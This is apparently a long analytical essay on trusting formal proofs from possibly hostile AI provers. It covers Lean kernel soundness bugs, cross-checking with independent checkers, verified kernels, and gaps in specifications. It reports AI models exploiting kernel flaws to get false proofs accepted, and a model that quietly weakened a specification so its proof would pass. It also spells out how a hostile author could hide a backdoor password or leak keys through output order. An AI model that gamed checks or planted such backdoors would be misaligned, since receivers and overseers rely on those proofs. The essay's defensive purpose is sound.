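A kernel bug is unlikely to cause an error in a paper written in good faith, because the known bugs needed unusual inputs that the front end doesn't normally produce. This reasoning doesn't apply to a certificate from a model that may have searched for such an input.

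### How much a kernel should contain

Several of the Lean bugs involved inductive types. The phantom parameters and the clashing names affected nested definitions, and the inconsistent comparisons affected a recursor. One response is to question why the kernel handles inductive types at all.

After the Collatz case, Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, asked on his blog, Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?* He said he was not gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and might find a monstrous one tomorrow. He objects to the design of systems such as Lean and Rocq, which store their proofs and, he argues, put too much inside the kernel.

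HOL Light, which follows the LCF design, shows how small a kernel can be. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* puts it at around 400 lines of code, about a twentieth the size of Lean's.

HOL Light's kernel has no special rules for trees or lists. When a user defines a tree, software outside the kernel finds existing mathematical objects that can represent trees. It then proves, by calling the kernel's basic functions, that these objects behave as trees should and that induction works for them. If this software omits a check, it may fail to complete the proof, but it can't create a false theorem. Lean's kernel accepts the definition of a tree directly and generates its recursor, the rule for induction and recursion on trees, so a missing check there can make the system unsound.

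Defenders of larger kernels reply that some part of the system has to handle inductive types and evaluate functions, whether or not it is called the kernel. Rocq and Lean evaluate recursive functions while they check proofs, which requires rules for recursion and a way to ensure that functions terminate. HOL Light's kernel can do little more than substitute an argument into a function, so any longer calculation has to go through it as a series of small logical steps.

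An LCF system can discard those steps as it goes, but a system that stores its proofs would have to keep them, which could make its certificates far larger and slower to check. Many users of Rocq and Lean also want to run their definitions as programs, which is easier when the logic includes evaluation.

These are good reasons for having the code, but they don't show that anyone has to trust it. If the code for inductive types runs outside the kernel, the kernel checks its results, as it does for any other prover. This takes extra time and storage, which may be acceptable for a short program from a hostile author but could be too much for a library the size of Mathlib. Lean has moved towards a larger kernel, and the timeline in Broekhoff (2025) lists several kernel extensions among the features of Lean 4.

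A partial remedy would keep the stored proofs but move the construction of nested types out of the kernel. For nested types, the kernel would then only check the result. This would take the auxiliary copies, where the phantom arguments disappeared, out of the trusted code. Some Lean users have discussed such a change.

A small kernel isn't necessarily correct either. Makarius Wenzel, a longtime developer of Isabelle, wrote in 2016 that it is wrong to assume any LCF-style prover is completely correct. Ken Kubota later quoted this remark and disagreed with it. Even a flawless 400-line kernel could give a wrong result if a counter in its runtime overflowed, as happened with Lean's kernel.

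*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* observes that the correctness of a kernel is itself a claim about a program. People can support that claim by keeping the kernel small enough to read, checking its certificates with an independent program, or proving the kernel correct in another theory.

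## Using several checkers, and proving a checker correct

Leonardo de Moura argued in March 2026 that when Lean has several independent checkers, an exploit must work against all of them at once. If a receiver requires three kernels to accept a certificate, a prover cannot succeed by exploiting a soundness bug in one kernel as long as another rejects the certificate. This works only if the kernels are independent, because a second kernel with the same mistakes as the first adds no protection.

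The receiver also has to require every kernel to accept the proof. Under a majority vote, the prover would need to fool only two kernels out of three. With unanimity, an extra kernel can never let in a false proof that the others would have stopped, provided that each runs in its own sandbox. Without sandboxes, a memory error in one kernel might let a hostile file interfere with the rest. Requiring unanimity does lose the receiver some correct proofs, since any kernel may wrongly reject one.

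Using several kernels also helps developers find bugs. If one kernel accepts a file that another rejects, developers can look for the reason without knowing in advance what kind of mistake to expect. Lean's developers noted in a June 2026 presentation that such disagreements expose bugs that neither kernel would catch alone.

### Nanoda, lean4lean and the Lean Kernel Arena

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda, the main independent checker, in Rust, while the official kernel is in C++. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* lists a setting for choosing which axioms to permit. In late November, nanoda used 16 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, about half as much as the official kernel. Bailey attributed its speed partly to simpler data structures, which are possible because nanoda only checks proofs.

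Mario Carneiro's announcement, *Lean4Lean* (2023), describes lean4lean as essentially a direct port of the official kernel's C++ code into Lean. A port copies the original's errors, and lean4lean did share one of the kernel's bugs because Carneiro had ported that part. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it is "not really an independent implementation". Its main advantage is that it is written in Lean, so people can prove theorems about it.

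Joachim Breitner opened the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026. It had five checkers by late February and listed 36 entries at the end of November, although some are variants of the same program. The checkers are written in languages including Rust, C++, Lean, Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. The test suite contains 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. Breitner also wrote a deliberately simple kernel for the site and offered a drink to anyone who finds a hole in it, since every hole points to a missing test.

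Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof. The others may still be unsound, because the suite covers only mistakes that somebody has thought of. For example, a checker should work out a type's computation rules itself and compare them with the rules in the file. A faulty checker might instead compare the file's rules with themselves, which always succeeds. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* detects this mistake, but an adversary will look for one that has no test yet.

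Lean4lean accepted none of the invalid proofs but rejected seven valid ones. A receiver who requires its approval therefore has to accept some delay, or ask the prover for a proof in a form lean4lean can handle.

Separate authors can also make the same mistake. Six entries, apparently from four projects judging by their names, accepted the same invalid proof about nested types. One likely cause is that Lean's checkers have no separate specification to follow. In a Lean Kernel Arena discussion, Breitner asked whether the specification was the official kernel, including its odd behaviour in corner cases. An author who is unsure what to accept will often consult the official code, and may copy a mistake from it.

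### How other checkers handled the flaws of 2026

Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs between July and September and recorded how other checkers handled most of them. The table covers all eight.

| Flaw in the official kernel or its runtime | Checkers that rejected the false proof or lacked the flaw | Other checkers that accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three flaws that did not expose comparator's users, including free variables in opaque declarations | Not needed, since comparator already blocked the attack | None reported |
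| Unchecked phantom parameters (the Collatz file) | Nanoda lacked this flaw | An older nanoda accepted the file because of an unrelated bug |
| Universe levels that may simplify to Prop | Nanoda | None reported |
| Comparisons that depended on earlier ones | Nanoda and lean-inductive-models | None reported |
| A proof mistaken for ordinary data | Lean4lean, which the developers believe lacked the flaw | Nanoda |
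| An overflowing reference counter | Every kernel that does not use Lean's runtime, including nanoda | None reported |

The entry for the universe-level flaw is based on a general remark in Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 that flaws that remain after export put comparator's users at risk unless they also run a checker such as nanoda.

A current copy of nanoda would have protected a receiver against four of the five flaws that a submitted proof could exploit, which is a large benefit for a few minutes of computing. But nanoda failed on the remaining flaw, even though Bailey had written nanoda separately, and the one false proof that became famous passed both kernels.

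Checkers can also fail together because they share a runtime, as the overflowing counter shows. According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, the flaw did not affect kernels built without Lean's runtime. Lean4lean runs on that runtime, so even completely rewriting its logic would not have ruled out the same memory error.

The short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on a false axiom, and every sound kernel that permits that axiom must accept the proof, so checking it with more kernels would not have helped.

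### Why the Collatz file passed two kernels

A prover can't normally fool two kernels by putting two exploits in one file, because each kernel would reject the part written for the other. For the attack to succeed, both kernels must accept every part of the file.

The phantom-parameter flaw made it much easier to fool two checkers with one proof. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2, the nature of the bug allowed a proof to exploit it and an unrelated bug in another checker at the same time. The official kernel never checked the argument supplied for a phantom parameter, so that argument only had to get past nanoda. An older version of nanoda had a bug that let it through, but the latest version would have rejected the file.

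Some pairs of bugs can't be combined in a single file that fools both kernels. A missing check is particularly dangerous because one kernel leaves part of the file unexamined, and a hostile prover can then use that part to exploit a bug in the other kernel.

### What independence is worth in numbers

Nobody has measured the chance that a checker contains a flaw an adversary could exploit, but suppose it is 1% for each of two checkers. If flaws in the two checkers occur independently, the chance that both have one is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

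Suppose that a tenth of each checker's risk comes from causes that affect both, such as a shared misreading of Lean's rules. These causes give a 0.1% chance that both checkers are flawed. The remaining 0.9% for each checker is independent and adds 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for full independence.

A third checker with the same shared causes would only reduce the total to about 0.10%. A receiver therefore gains more from one checker that avoids those causes than from several that share them. Writing a checker in a different programming language helps against runtime errors but does little against a misunderstanding of the logic. If one AI model writes several of the checkers, its tendencies may become another shared cause.

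Even 0.11% is too optimistic when the prover is hostile. An honest proof that happens to trigger a bug in one kernel will almost never trigger an unrelated bug in another, so two kernels protect very well against accidents. A hostile prover can search each kernel separately for bugs. If it finds a pair that can be combined, it can build one file that exploits both, so unrelated bugs help it as much as shared ones.

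The search also makes 1% the wrong starting point. An AI model that can find a bug in one kernel can probably find one in the other, so both risks rise together. If the model had a 30% chance of success against each kernel, the same calculation would give a 3% risk from shared causes and about 7% from unrelated bugs, or 10% in all. Full independence would reduce the total only to 9%.

### Proving that a checker follows the rules

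Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) lists testing, a separate implementation and formal verification as three ways to guard against mistakes in a kernel. He expects the least from testing, because soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never considered that something could go wrong. A proof about the kernel has to cover those places too.

A proof that a checker is correct starts from a precise definition of the logic. Carneiro uses six kinds of expression and one relation, which holds when two expressions are equal and have a given type. An expression has a type if it is equal to itself at that type. Thirteen rules define the relation, including proof irrelevance, which OpenAI's models found a way around in August.

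The next step is to prove that each function in the checker follows this definition. For example, if a function reports that two expressions are equal, they must be equal under the rules. Carneiro has proved basic properties of the rules and verified some representative functions of lean4lean, leaving the rest as future work. The project has already exposed a soundness bug in the kernel, which has since been fixed.

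Its largest theoretical gap concerns inductive types. One of the thirteen rules lets a declaration add new equations to the logic, and inductive types need these equations to compute. Carneiro has not yet determined exactly which equations a valid inductive type may add. The proof is therefore missing for the code in Lean's kernel that handles inductive types, where several of the 2026 flaws occurred.

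MetaRocq, a similar project for Rocq, has gone further. Its developers formalised the theory of Rocq inside Rocq, built a kernel for a large part of it, and proved that this kernel accepts exactly the terms that the formalised rules allow. The proof assumes that every calculation in the theory terminates, and it takes Rocq's test for acceptable recursive functions as given.

Candle has the most complete result of the three, though for a simpler logic. It is a version of HOL Light, and its developers used the proof assistant HOL4 to prove that it produces only theorems that are true in higher-order logic. Their proof extends to the machine code because they wrote Candle in CakeML, a language with a verified compiler. But Candle can't check Lean certificates, so a receiver would have to ask for a proof in HOL Light instead.

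Lean now includes kernels that de Moura's October announcement calls verified. The assurance this adds depends on which theorem their developers proved and whether it also covers the runtime, where the reference counter overflowed.

Anyone who relies on a verified checker still trusts several things:

- The system that checked the correctness proof. If Lean's kernel accepts a false theorem about lean4lean, lean4lean may be wrong too.
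- The definition of the logic. If it omits a restriction, the checker can follow the definition perfectly and still accept a false statement.
- The software that reads the certificate and displays the result, unless the proof covers it.
- The compiler, unless the proof reaches the machine code, as it does for Candle.
- The operating system and the processor.

Proving a checker correct in a different system reduces the first risk. Candle's proof, for instance, depends on HOL4's kernel, not Candle's own. A hostile prover would have to exploit an error in the checker's definition or proof, or in the software and hardware below it. The people who wrote the correctness proof presumably had no wish to help. The receiver should not accept a "verified" checker from the same source as the certificate, because the source could have hidden an error in both.

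### What a logic cannot prove about itself

If a logic is contradictory, even a correct checker for it will accept a proof of False. Proving a checker correct therefore doesn't show that its logic is consistent. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and an algorithm can list its axioms.

Lean can prove that a verified kernel such as lean4lean follows Lean's rules, which is a statement about a program. It can't also prove that those rules never lead to False unless it assumes something stronger than they provide. A proof without such an assumption would show that the rules are inconsistent, because only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency.

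This is why MetaRocq has to assume termination. If every calculation in Rocq's theory terminates, the theory is consistent, so Rocq can't prove termination by itself. HOL Light's developer, John Harrison, faced the same limit when he verified a model of its kernel. He used HOL Light to prove that its logic is consistent if the axiom of infinity, which guarantees an infinite collection, is left out. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add an axiom that provides larger collections.

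Logicians can still prove *relative consistency*, meaning that if one theory is free of contradictions, so is another. Carneiro did this for Lean in a 2019 thesis, according to *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025). He interpreted Lean's types as sets and its rules as facts about those sets, so a contradiction in Lean would imply a contradiction in set theory.

The set theory is ZFC, the standard foundation of mathematics, together with *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinite sizes so large that the usual ways of building sets can't reach them from below. Lean's levels of types need ever larger collections of sets, but any single proof uses only finitely many levels, so it is enough to assume that n inaccessible cardinals exist for each finite number n. A weaker assumption of this kind would not be enough, because for every finite n, one can construct a model of ZFC with n inaccessible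 cardinals in Lean.

Set theorists have worked with much stronger assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction, so an adversary is far more likely to find an error in a kernel's code than a contradiction. But the 2019 proof covers Lean 3's logic. Lean 4's kernel added nested inductive types and a new rule for equality between structures, and Carneiro notes that the old proof no longer applies directly. Sebastian Ullrich has covered some of the changes.

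The thesis also proved that Lean's test for equality is not transitive. Seven years later, OpenAI's models exploited that property through the kernel's stored comparisons, which shows that a theorem about the logic helps only if the code is consistent with it.

### A proof of 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis shows how people can accept a proof that nobody has read in full. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge said a printed version of the proof would be far too long for any human to check. Mathematicians had to read only the statement and the definitions behind it. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that these express the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it.

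TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people then built the library independently and obtained the same proof file. This showed that the file did not depend on one person's computer. They ran the checkers on the exported proof so that malicious code in the source files could not affect the result.

*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) describes the main checks, which Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded in a public log:

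| Check | Result by November 22 |
|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| Independent kernels on the complete export | Accepted |
| Lean4lean on every module | Accepted |
| Two tools that compare theorem statements | All five main theorems matched |
| Official kernel on the complete export | Still running |

TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that Nanoda alone checked 1,484,729 declarations. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately compiled the modules and checked which axioms the theorems used.

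Together these checks address the statement, the axioms and the kernel's code, so nobody had to trust Claude or follow its reasoning. Understanding the proof is a separate task, and the mathematician James Maynard pointed out that establishing a theorem doesn't explain why it is true.

A receiver can use the same procedure for a short program from a hostile author. The kernels are free to download, and a small certificate takes seconds to check, while the Riemann proof took days. Deciding what the certificate should prove is harder, because the receiver usually has to write a new program's specification from scratch, whereas mathematicians had agreed on the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis long before Claude proved it.

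## What the specification leaves open to a hostile author

Suppose every safeguard described so far has worked. The kernel is sound, it has checked the right statement using only the permitted axioms, and the program meets its specification. The receiver then knows that the author chose one of the programs that meet the specification, but nothing else about the choice.

Write M(S) for the set of all programs that meet a specification S. A certificate for a program c proves that c belongs to M(S), without showing which member it is. An honest author tries to write what the receiver wants, so an honest program is a typical member of the set, and the proof mainly guards against slips. A hostile author picks the member that does most harm. If h(c) is the harm that c does, the worst case is

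W(S) = the largest value of h(c) for any program c in M(S).

Nobody can calculate W(S), but its definition helps compare specifications. When a receiver adds a requirement to S, every program that satisfies the new specification also satisfied the old one, so the worst case either falls or stays the same. It falls only if the new requirement excludes every program as bad as the old worst one.

The hostile author also needs a certificate for the program it chooses, but one is seldom hard to get, since a program that ignores its input is often easier to prove correct than an honest author's program.

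The LessWrong post *how to solve secure program synthesis* describes a future in which AI-written code is secure "regardless of model alignment", that is, whatever the model's aims. People would keep specifying more properties, and the system would keep changing the code until it provably had them. Adding a property can't make the worst program the specification allows any more harmful. But the plan excludes a harmful program only if people think of a property that the program lacks, however many other properties they specify.

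### A sorting program that returns nothing

A receiver wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and requires that each number in the output be no larger than the next. A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

The receiver would notice an empty list at once, so a hostile author would choose something less obvious. For example, a program meant to sort a day's bank transfers by amount could return a correctly ordered list that omits every transfer to one account.

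A specification that requires only a sorted output of the same length as the input is too weak, because a program can meet it by returning a row of zeros. If the output must also contain the same values as the input, the program can still turn 5, 3, 5 into 3, 3, 5. The receiver has to require that every value occur in the output exactly as often as in the input. For a list of numbers, only one output then meets the specification.

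Sorting records gives a hostile author more room. If the program sorts customers by date of birth, ten customers born on the same day can appear in any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders. A program with access to a secret could use the order to encode 21 bits of it, and seven such groups could carry a 128-bit encryption key to anyone who knows the encoding. The program's receiver can prevent this by requiring customers with the same date of birth to keep their original order.

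### A login program with a second password

Suppose the specification for a login program requires that anyone who enters the right password be let in. A program that lets everyone in meets that specification. A more careful hostile author would write a program that refuses every wrong password except one, which only the author knows. Ordinary users and random tests are very unlikely to try that password.

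Suppose a specification requires a login program to let a user in if the password is right. It doesn't require the program to refuse anyone, so a hostile author can add a second password and still prove that the program meets the specification. The receiver can fix this by requiring the program to let a user in *if and only if* the password is right. The program with the second password violates the "only if" half, so a sound kernel will reject any certificate for it.

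Several things remain open even then:

- The meaning of "right". Most systems store a short fingerprint of each password and compare fingerprints. If a fingerprint has only 32 bits, about one wrong password in 4.3 billion counts as right, and a computer can soon find one.
- The stored passwords. The program could decide every attempt correctly and also replace the administrator's password during someone else's login. The receiver has to require that logging in leave the stored passwords unchanged.
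- Everything else the program outputs, such as the wording of a refusal or an entry in a log file, which could contain the password.

Some verified security software has similarly one-sided specifications. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp reports a proof that a signature made with a freshly generated key passes verification in the LMS and HSS digital signature schemes. A verification routine that accepted every signature would also have this property. Philipp relies on published test data and comparison with other implementations for the rest.

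The specification of his later LRAT checker has the opposite gap. It requires the checker to accept only valid refutations, but doesn't require it to accept all of them. As Philipp points out, a checker that rejected certain valid certificates on a hidden signal would therefore meet the specification. He suggests also requiring a proof that the checker accepts every valid certificate.

### Empty conditions, missing properties and wrong definitions

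A specification usually has a *precondition*, which the input must satisfy, and a *postcondition*, which the output must then satisfy. The author can make the code do anything with an input that fails the precondition. If no input can satisfy the precondition, the specification is *vacuous* and every program meets it.

*Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a specification constructed to show how easily people can miss an overly restrictive precondition. Its postcondition accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition excluded every input the program was supposed to handle. The receiver can guard against this by requiring a proof that every input the program will actually receive satisfies the precondition, or by blocking inputs that don't satisfy it before they reach the program.

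A precondition can also be too narrow even when some inputs satisfy it. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an AI-written specification for a function that swaps a letter between upper and lower case and leaves other characters unchanged. The precondition excludes characters such as "+", although the function should handle them.

The same specification's postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned every lower-case letter into Q would pass. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, in which the task is to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. An AI model's specification required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still pass.

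Wrong definitions are harder to see, because the main statement looks correct. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should find the largest number in a list. Its postcondition is called MaxCorrect, but the definition requires only that the result not be negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program can return 0 and still satisfy the postcondition.

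People also write specifications that permit wrong answers. Nair and colleagues describe one for the area of a triangle in CLEVER, a curated collection of test problems. Its author wanted to treat a base of zero separately but misplaced a condition, so the whole requirement applies only when the base is zero. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, the specification permits an area of 999. Moving the condition fixes the error, but somebody must read the definition closely enough to notice it.

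### Definitions left to the prover

Sometimes the receiver deliberately leaves a definition blank. Comparator, the tool that compares a submitted proof with the receiver's challenge statement, supports this for questions whose answer the receiver doesn't know.

A receiver who wants to know whether a conjecture is true might ask the prover to define A and prove that "the conjecture holds if and only if A", expecting A to be "true" or "false". Reservoir's page on comparator warns that the prover can instead define A as the conjecture itself. The statement then becomes "the conjecture holds if and only if the conjecture holds", which takes one step to prove. This submission passes comparator's checks that the definition has the right name and type and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

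According to Reservoir, an additional verifier, possibly a person, must always check whether the definition answers the question. For a yes-or-no question, the receiver can avoid the need for this check by setting two challenges with nothing left blank, one for the conjecture and one for its negation.

A specification can safely leave some blanks for the author to fill in. If it requires any number greater than 37, for example, 38 is a valid answer. But a receiver who lets the author define "safe" has no protection, because the author could define every program as safe.

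### Free outputs and unlimited time

When a specification permits more than one output, the author's program chooses which one to give, and that choice can carry information. The order of the ten customers is one example. Philipp notes another in his own system, where a checker could decide every certificate correctly, copy its input to an extra output, and still meet its specification. He didn't build such a checker, but none of his automatic tools look for one.

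Some programs, such as those that generate encryption keys, must be able to return many different outputs. A hostile author could write a key generator that returns only keys the author can predict. Each of these keys is permitted, so a requirement on individual outputs can't exclude the program.

Specifications also often omit time and memory. VerusEval, by Wang and colleagues, follows the usual definition, under which a program meets its specification if its output is right whenever it finishes, so a program that never finishes meets every such specification. Many tools also require a proof that the program terminates, but this doesn't limit how long it can run. The receiver can ask for a proof that the program finishes within a set number of steps, or have the operating system stop it after a fixed time. Stopping the program is simpler, but a hostile author may then be able to choose when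 the service fails.

### An unaltered specification can still be wrong

A specification has *integrity* if nobody has altered it since the receiver approved it, and it is *correct* if it requires what the receiver meant. Machines can check integrity well. Comparator confirms that the prover proved the receiver's own statement, and Philipp's system freezes specifications against edits, though Philipp notes that "a wrong specification can be frozen." Neither tool can check correctness, because what the receiver meant isn't in any file.

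Copying a published standard doesn't guarantee a correct specification. In SMT-LIB, the standard language for solvers, Philipp found that the definition of one operation has a misplaced parenthesis. A literal reading of another definition gives different results from the solver Z3 on 12,867 inputs. His specifications follow the standard's apparent intended meaning, which required judgement to determine.

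### What escaped 49,280 proofs

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) shows what specifications miss in real security software. AI agents wrote all but 1,800 of the software collection's 77,700 lines of Ada/SPARK. The collection includes encryption, digital signatures, and programs for secure connections and messaging. SPARK's verifier proved all 49,280 *proof obligations*, the separate statements it derives from the code and its annotations.

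Those obligations differ greatly in strength. The verifier proved that the code for the SHA hash functions, the AES cipher and the X25519 key-agreement method computes what a mathematical model requires. For all the network protocols and all the methods meant to withstand quantum computers, it proved little more than the absence of run-time errors, such as reading outside an array. An encryption program that returned every message unencrypted could pass that check.

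Two serious defects escaped:

| Defect | Property that nobody had specified | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| In FrodoKEM, a method of exchanging keys, the encoder packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version | The encoder's output for each version | Official test data for the larger versions |
| In SSH, a protocol for remote login, the program combined two of the values behind each session key in the wrong order | The formula for the session keys | A connection to OpenSSH, an independent implementation |

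Philipp describes the FrodoKEM defect as a correct proof of a wrong specification. But his table lists only the absence of run-time errors as proved for FrodoKEM, so the specification seems to have contained nothing about the encoder's result. If so, both defects are cases of a property missing from the specification.

The SSH error almost went unnoticed. The opening exchange doesn't use the session keys, so the connection seemed to work until the first encrypted packet arrived and decrypted to nonsense. Connecting two copies of the agent's own program would not have revealed the error, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

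Both defects were honest mistakes, and ordinary use of the software exposed them. A hostile author would avoid such exposure, for example by writing an encoder that handles every published example correctly but gets a few other inputs wrong. Only a specification of the encoder's output would rule out such an encoder.

Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their prose. The swapped values would then have made the proof fail. Receivers would still need to review those specifications, because he later found errors in SMT-LIB.

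### How often AI-written specifications fall short

Proofs have become cheap to produce. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on VeriContest, a set of about a thousand programming problems with expert-reviewed specifications. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours, for $1,792. Writing specifications remains harder for models. In the 1,006-problem version of *VeriContest* (2026), the strongest of ten models scored 97.51% for writing programs from a description, but only 57.16% for writing specifications.

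If an AI model also writes the specification, the specification may be flawed even when Verus accepts the proof. VerusEval examines 13,716 AI-written files for 762 tasks, where each file contains a program, its specification and a proof. Wang and colleagues ran three further checks on the files that Verus accepted: whether the specification was vacuous, whether it gave the right verdict on sample inputs and outputs, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference specification. Only 42.3% passed all three without a warning.

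The samples alone rejected 23.6% of the accepted files, which is good evidence of real errors. Failure to prove equivalence is weaker evidence, because two specifications can be equivalent without the tool finding a proof. The reference may also be wrong. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 references as suspicious and judged that 36 were probably defective. When they repaired one, 10 of the 11 files that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent.

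Vempaty and colleagues report a more extreme figure from reproducing an earlier system that writes programs in the language Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the system's answers to HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, but 94.7% of the accepted answers had no postcondition. The acceptance rate alone would therefore have badly misled a reader. The missing postconditions reflect how the system's designers set it up more than what the model could do, since the example in the prompt had no postcondition either.

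One system requires every component to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs in one test set failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 in another. Weak specifications may have caused some of these failures, as may errors in translating the programs into Rust.

An AI model can also copy an error from the program into the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 incorrect C programs and descriptions of what the programs should do, without telling the models that the programs were wrong. A good specification should make verification fail for these programs.

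| Model | Usable specifications | Wrong program verified | Specification copied the error | Specification too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 83 | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 69 | 36 | 33 |

For each model, only about a quarter of the 903 programs received a specification that the researchers classified, using tests, as faithful to the description. Most of the other specifications were unusable, wrong in a way that made verification fail, or too complicated to classify.

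The contestants who wrote these C programs had made mistakes, but a hostile author could write code and comments to mislead whoever derives the specification from them. The receiver should therefore have the specification written before anyone sees the code.

That precaution makes the proof harder to obtain. In the same study, the models wrote specifications for 500 correct programs. When they were given only the code, 341 of 1,500 attempts led to successful verification, but when they were given the description and the function's name and inputs instead, only 139 did. Part of the difference arises because the models also had to supply loop invariants, which are hard to guess without seeing the loop. A receiver can leave the invariants to the prover, since they are part of the proof rather than the requirement.

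The prover must not be allowed to weaken the specification. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) let an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, write and revise the specifications for ten small Python programs. When the model couldn't prove a complicated postcondition, it switched to the simplest one available. Ten programs is a tiny sample, but a system that rewards successful proofs gives any model an incentive to do the same.

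### Errors in benchmark statements

Mathematical test problems for AI provers offer another measure of how often formal statements are faulty. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings for 10,318 problems. Machine-checked proofs confirmed 398 of the warnings, for example by giving a counterexample or by showing that a statement's assumptions contradict each other.

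These figures show the kinds of mistake that people and AI models make, but they don't give an error rate. Many problems appear in several versions, many of the warnings are false alarms, and half of the confirmed cases come from a single collection that stated its problems as axioms. Some mistakes arise from Lean's own conventions. A formula that looks right can mean something else because, in Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and dividing by zero also gives 0.

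A prover can find such a gap without looking for one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved Problem 124 in a well-known list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. The formal statement was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found an easy proof. A hostile author who searches a specification for its weakest point should be at least as good at finding such gaps.

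### What the remedies miss

Human review is the only remedy that compares the specification with what the receiver wants. A reviewer has to read every definition, including those it depends on, because a name such as MaxCorrect doesn't show what the definition requires. However, reviewers are better at spotting a wrong line than a missing one, and the faulty triangle specification remained in a curated collection.

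AI models can help find errors, but they also raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems chosen because people had already labelled the errors in them. The model caught 91% of the errors the researchers asked about, but only 24% of its alarms were correct.

Two people can also write specifications separately and ask a prover to show that each implies the other. If the specifications are not equivalent, at least one person has misunderstood something. This method misses any property that both people forgot, and the prover may fail to find a proof even when the specifications are equivalent. Nair and colleagues give an example in which one specification requires the result of adding x and y to equal x + y, and the other requires the result minus x minus y to equal 0. The automatic search found no proof that they are equivalent.

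A receiver can also prove that the specification rejects bad programs. For the sorting example, the receiver would ask for proofs that it rejects a program that returns an empty list, one that returns zeros and one that drops an entry. This covers only the bad programs that the receiver thought of. Proving that every input has only one permitted output is better, because it excludes every program with a different result, but many tasks, such as generating keys, need more than one permitted output. The kernel can check both kinds of proof like any others.

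A specification can be tested by running it on examples. *VERINA* (2025), another set of programming problems in Lean, supplies correct outputs that a specification must accept and wrong ones that it must reject. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) studied 110 Dafny programs and found that ordinary test assertions exposed weak or missing postconditions in code the verifier had accepted. Adding statements that the verifier should reject helped in a few other cases, where a precondition was too weak or a postcondition too strong.

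Tests can reject only the wrong outputs that somebody chose to include, so they are unlikely to catch a specification that permits one harmful exception. Some specifications can't be run at all. Serbanuta and colleagues could validate only 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications with the available tests. For most of the other 349, the tests couldn't finish or the specification covered too many values to try. An AI agent reviewed those 349, some only by sampling, and found none that was wrong.

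Preventing a program from hiding secret information in its output requires a different kind of requirement, called an *information-flow* property, which compares two runs of the program. If the runs differ only in their secret inputs, their public outputs must be the same. A sorting program with this property can't reveal a secret key through the order of the ten customers, because changing the key would then change the order, which the property forbids. The receiver doesn't have to foresee which output the author might use to leak the key.

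The property has to allow exceptions. A login program's reply must depend on the secret password, so each attempt reveals whether one guess was right. The property also doesn't prevent other kinds of harm. A program that accepts a second password written into its code can still have the property, because that password isn't a secret input. So can a program that drops bank transfers or generates predictable keys. The proof covers only the outputs that the receiver included in the model, so if the model omits response time, a program can still reveal a secret by how long it takes to answer.

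## From the proved model to the program that runs

A certificate proves a theorem about a mathematical model of a program, which can differ from the machine code the processor runs. Suppose a program computes the average of two whole numbers as (x + y)/2, and a certificate proves that the result always lies between x and y. This is true of ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit. But if the compiled program stores numbers in 32 bits and lets large sums wrap around, it computes the average of 2,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000 as −147,483,648. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, but the theorem is about a different program from the one the receiver is running.

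ammkrn, in *What is the kernel?*, lists what running a compiled Lean program adds to the trusted computing base: Lean's compiler, which turns Lean into C, the C compiler that produces the machine code, and any hand-written code that replaces Lean functions.

For the theorem to hold of the running program, every layer has to do its part:

| Layer | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Source code | Be the same code that the proof describes |
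| Translation into the prover's language | Produce a definition that behaves like the source on every input |
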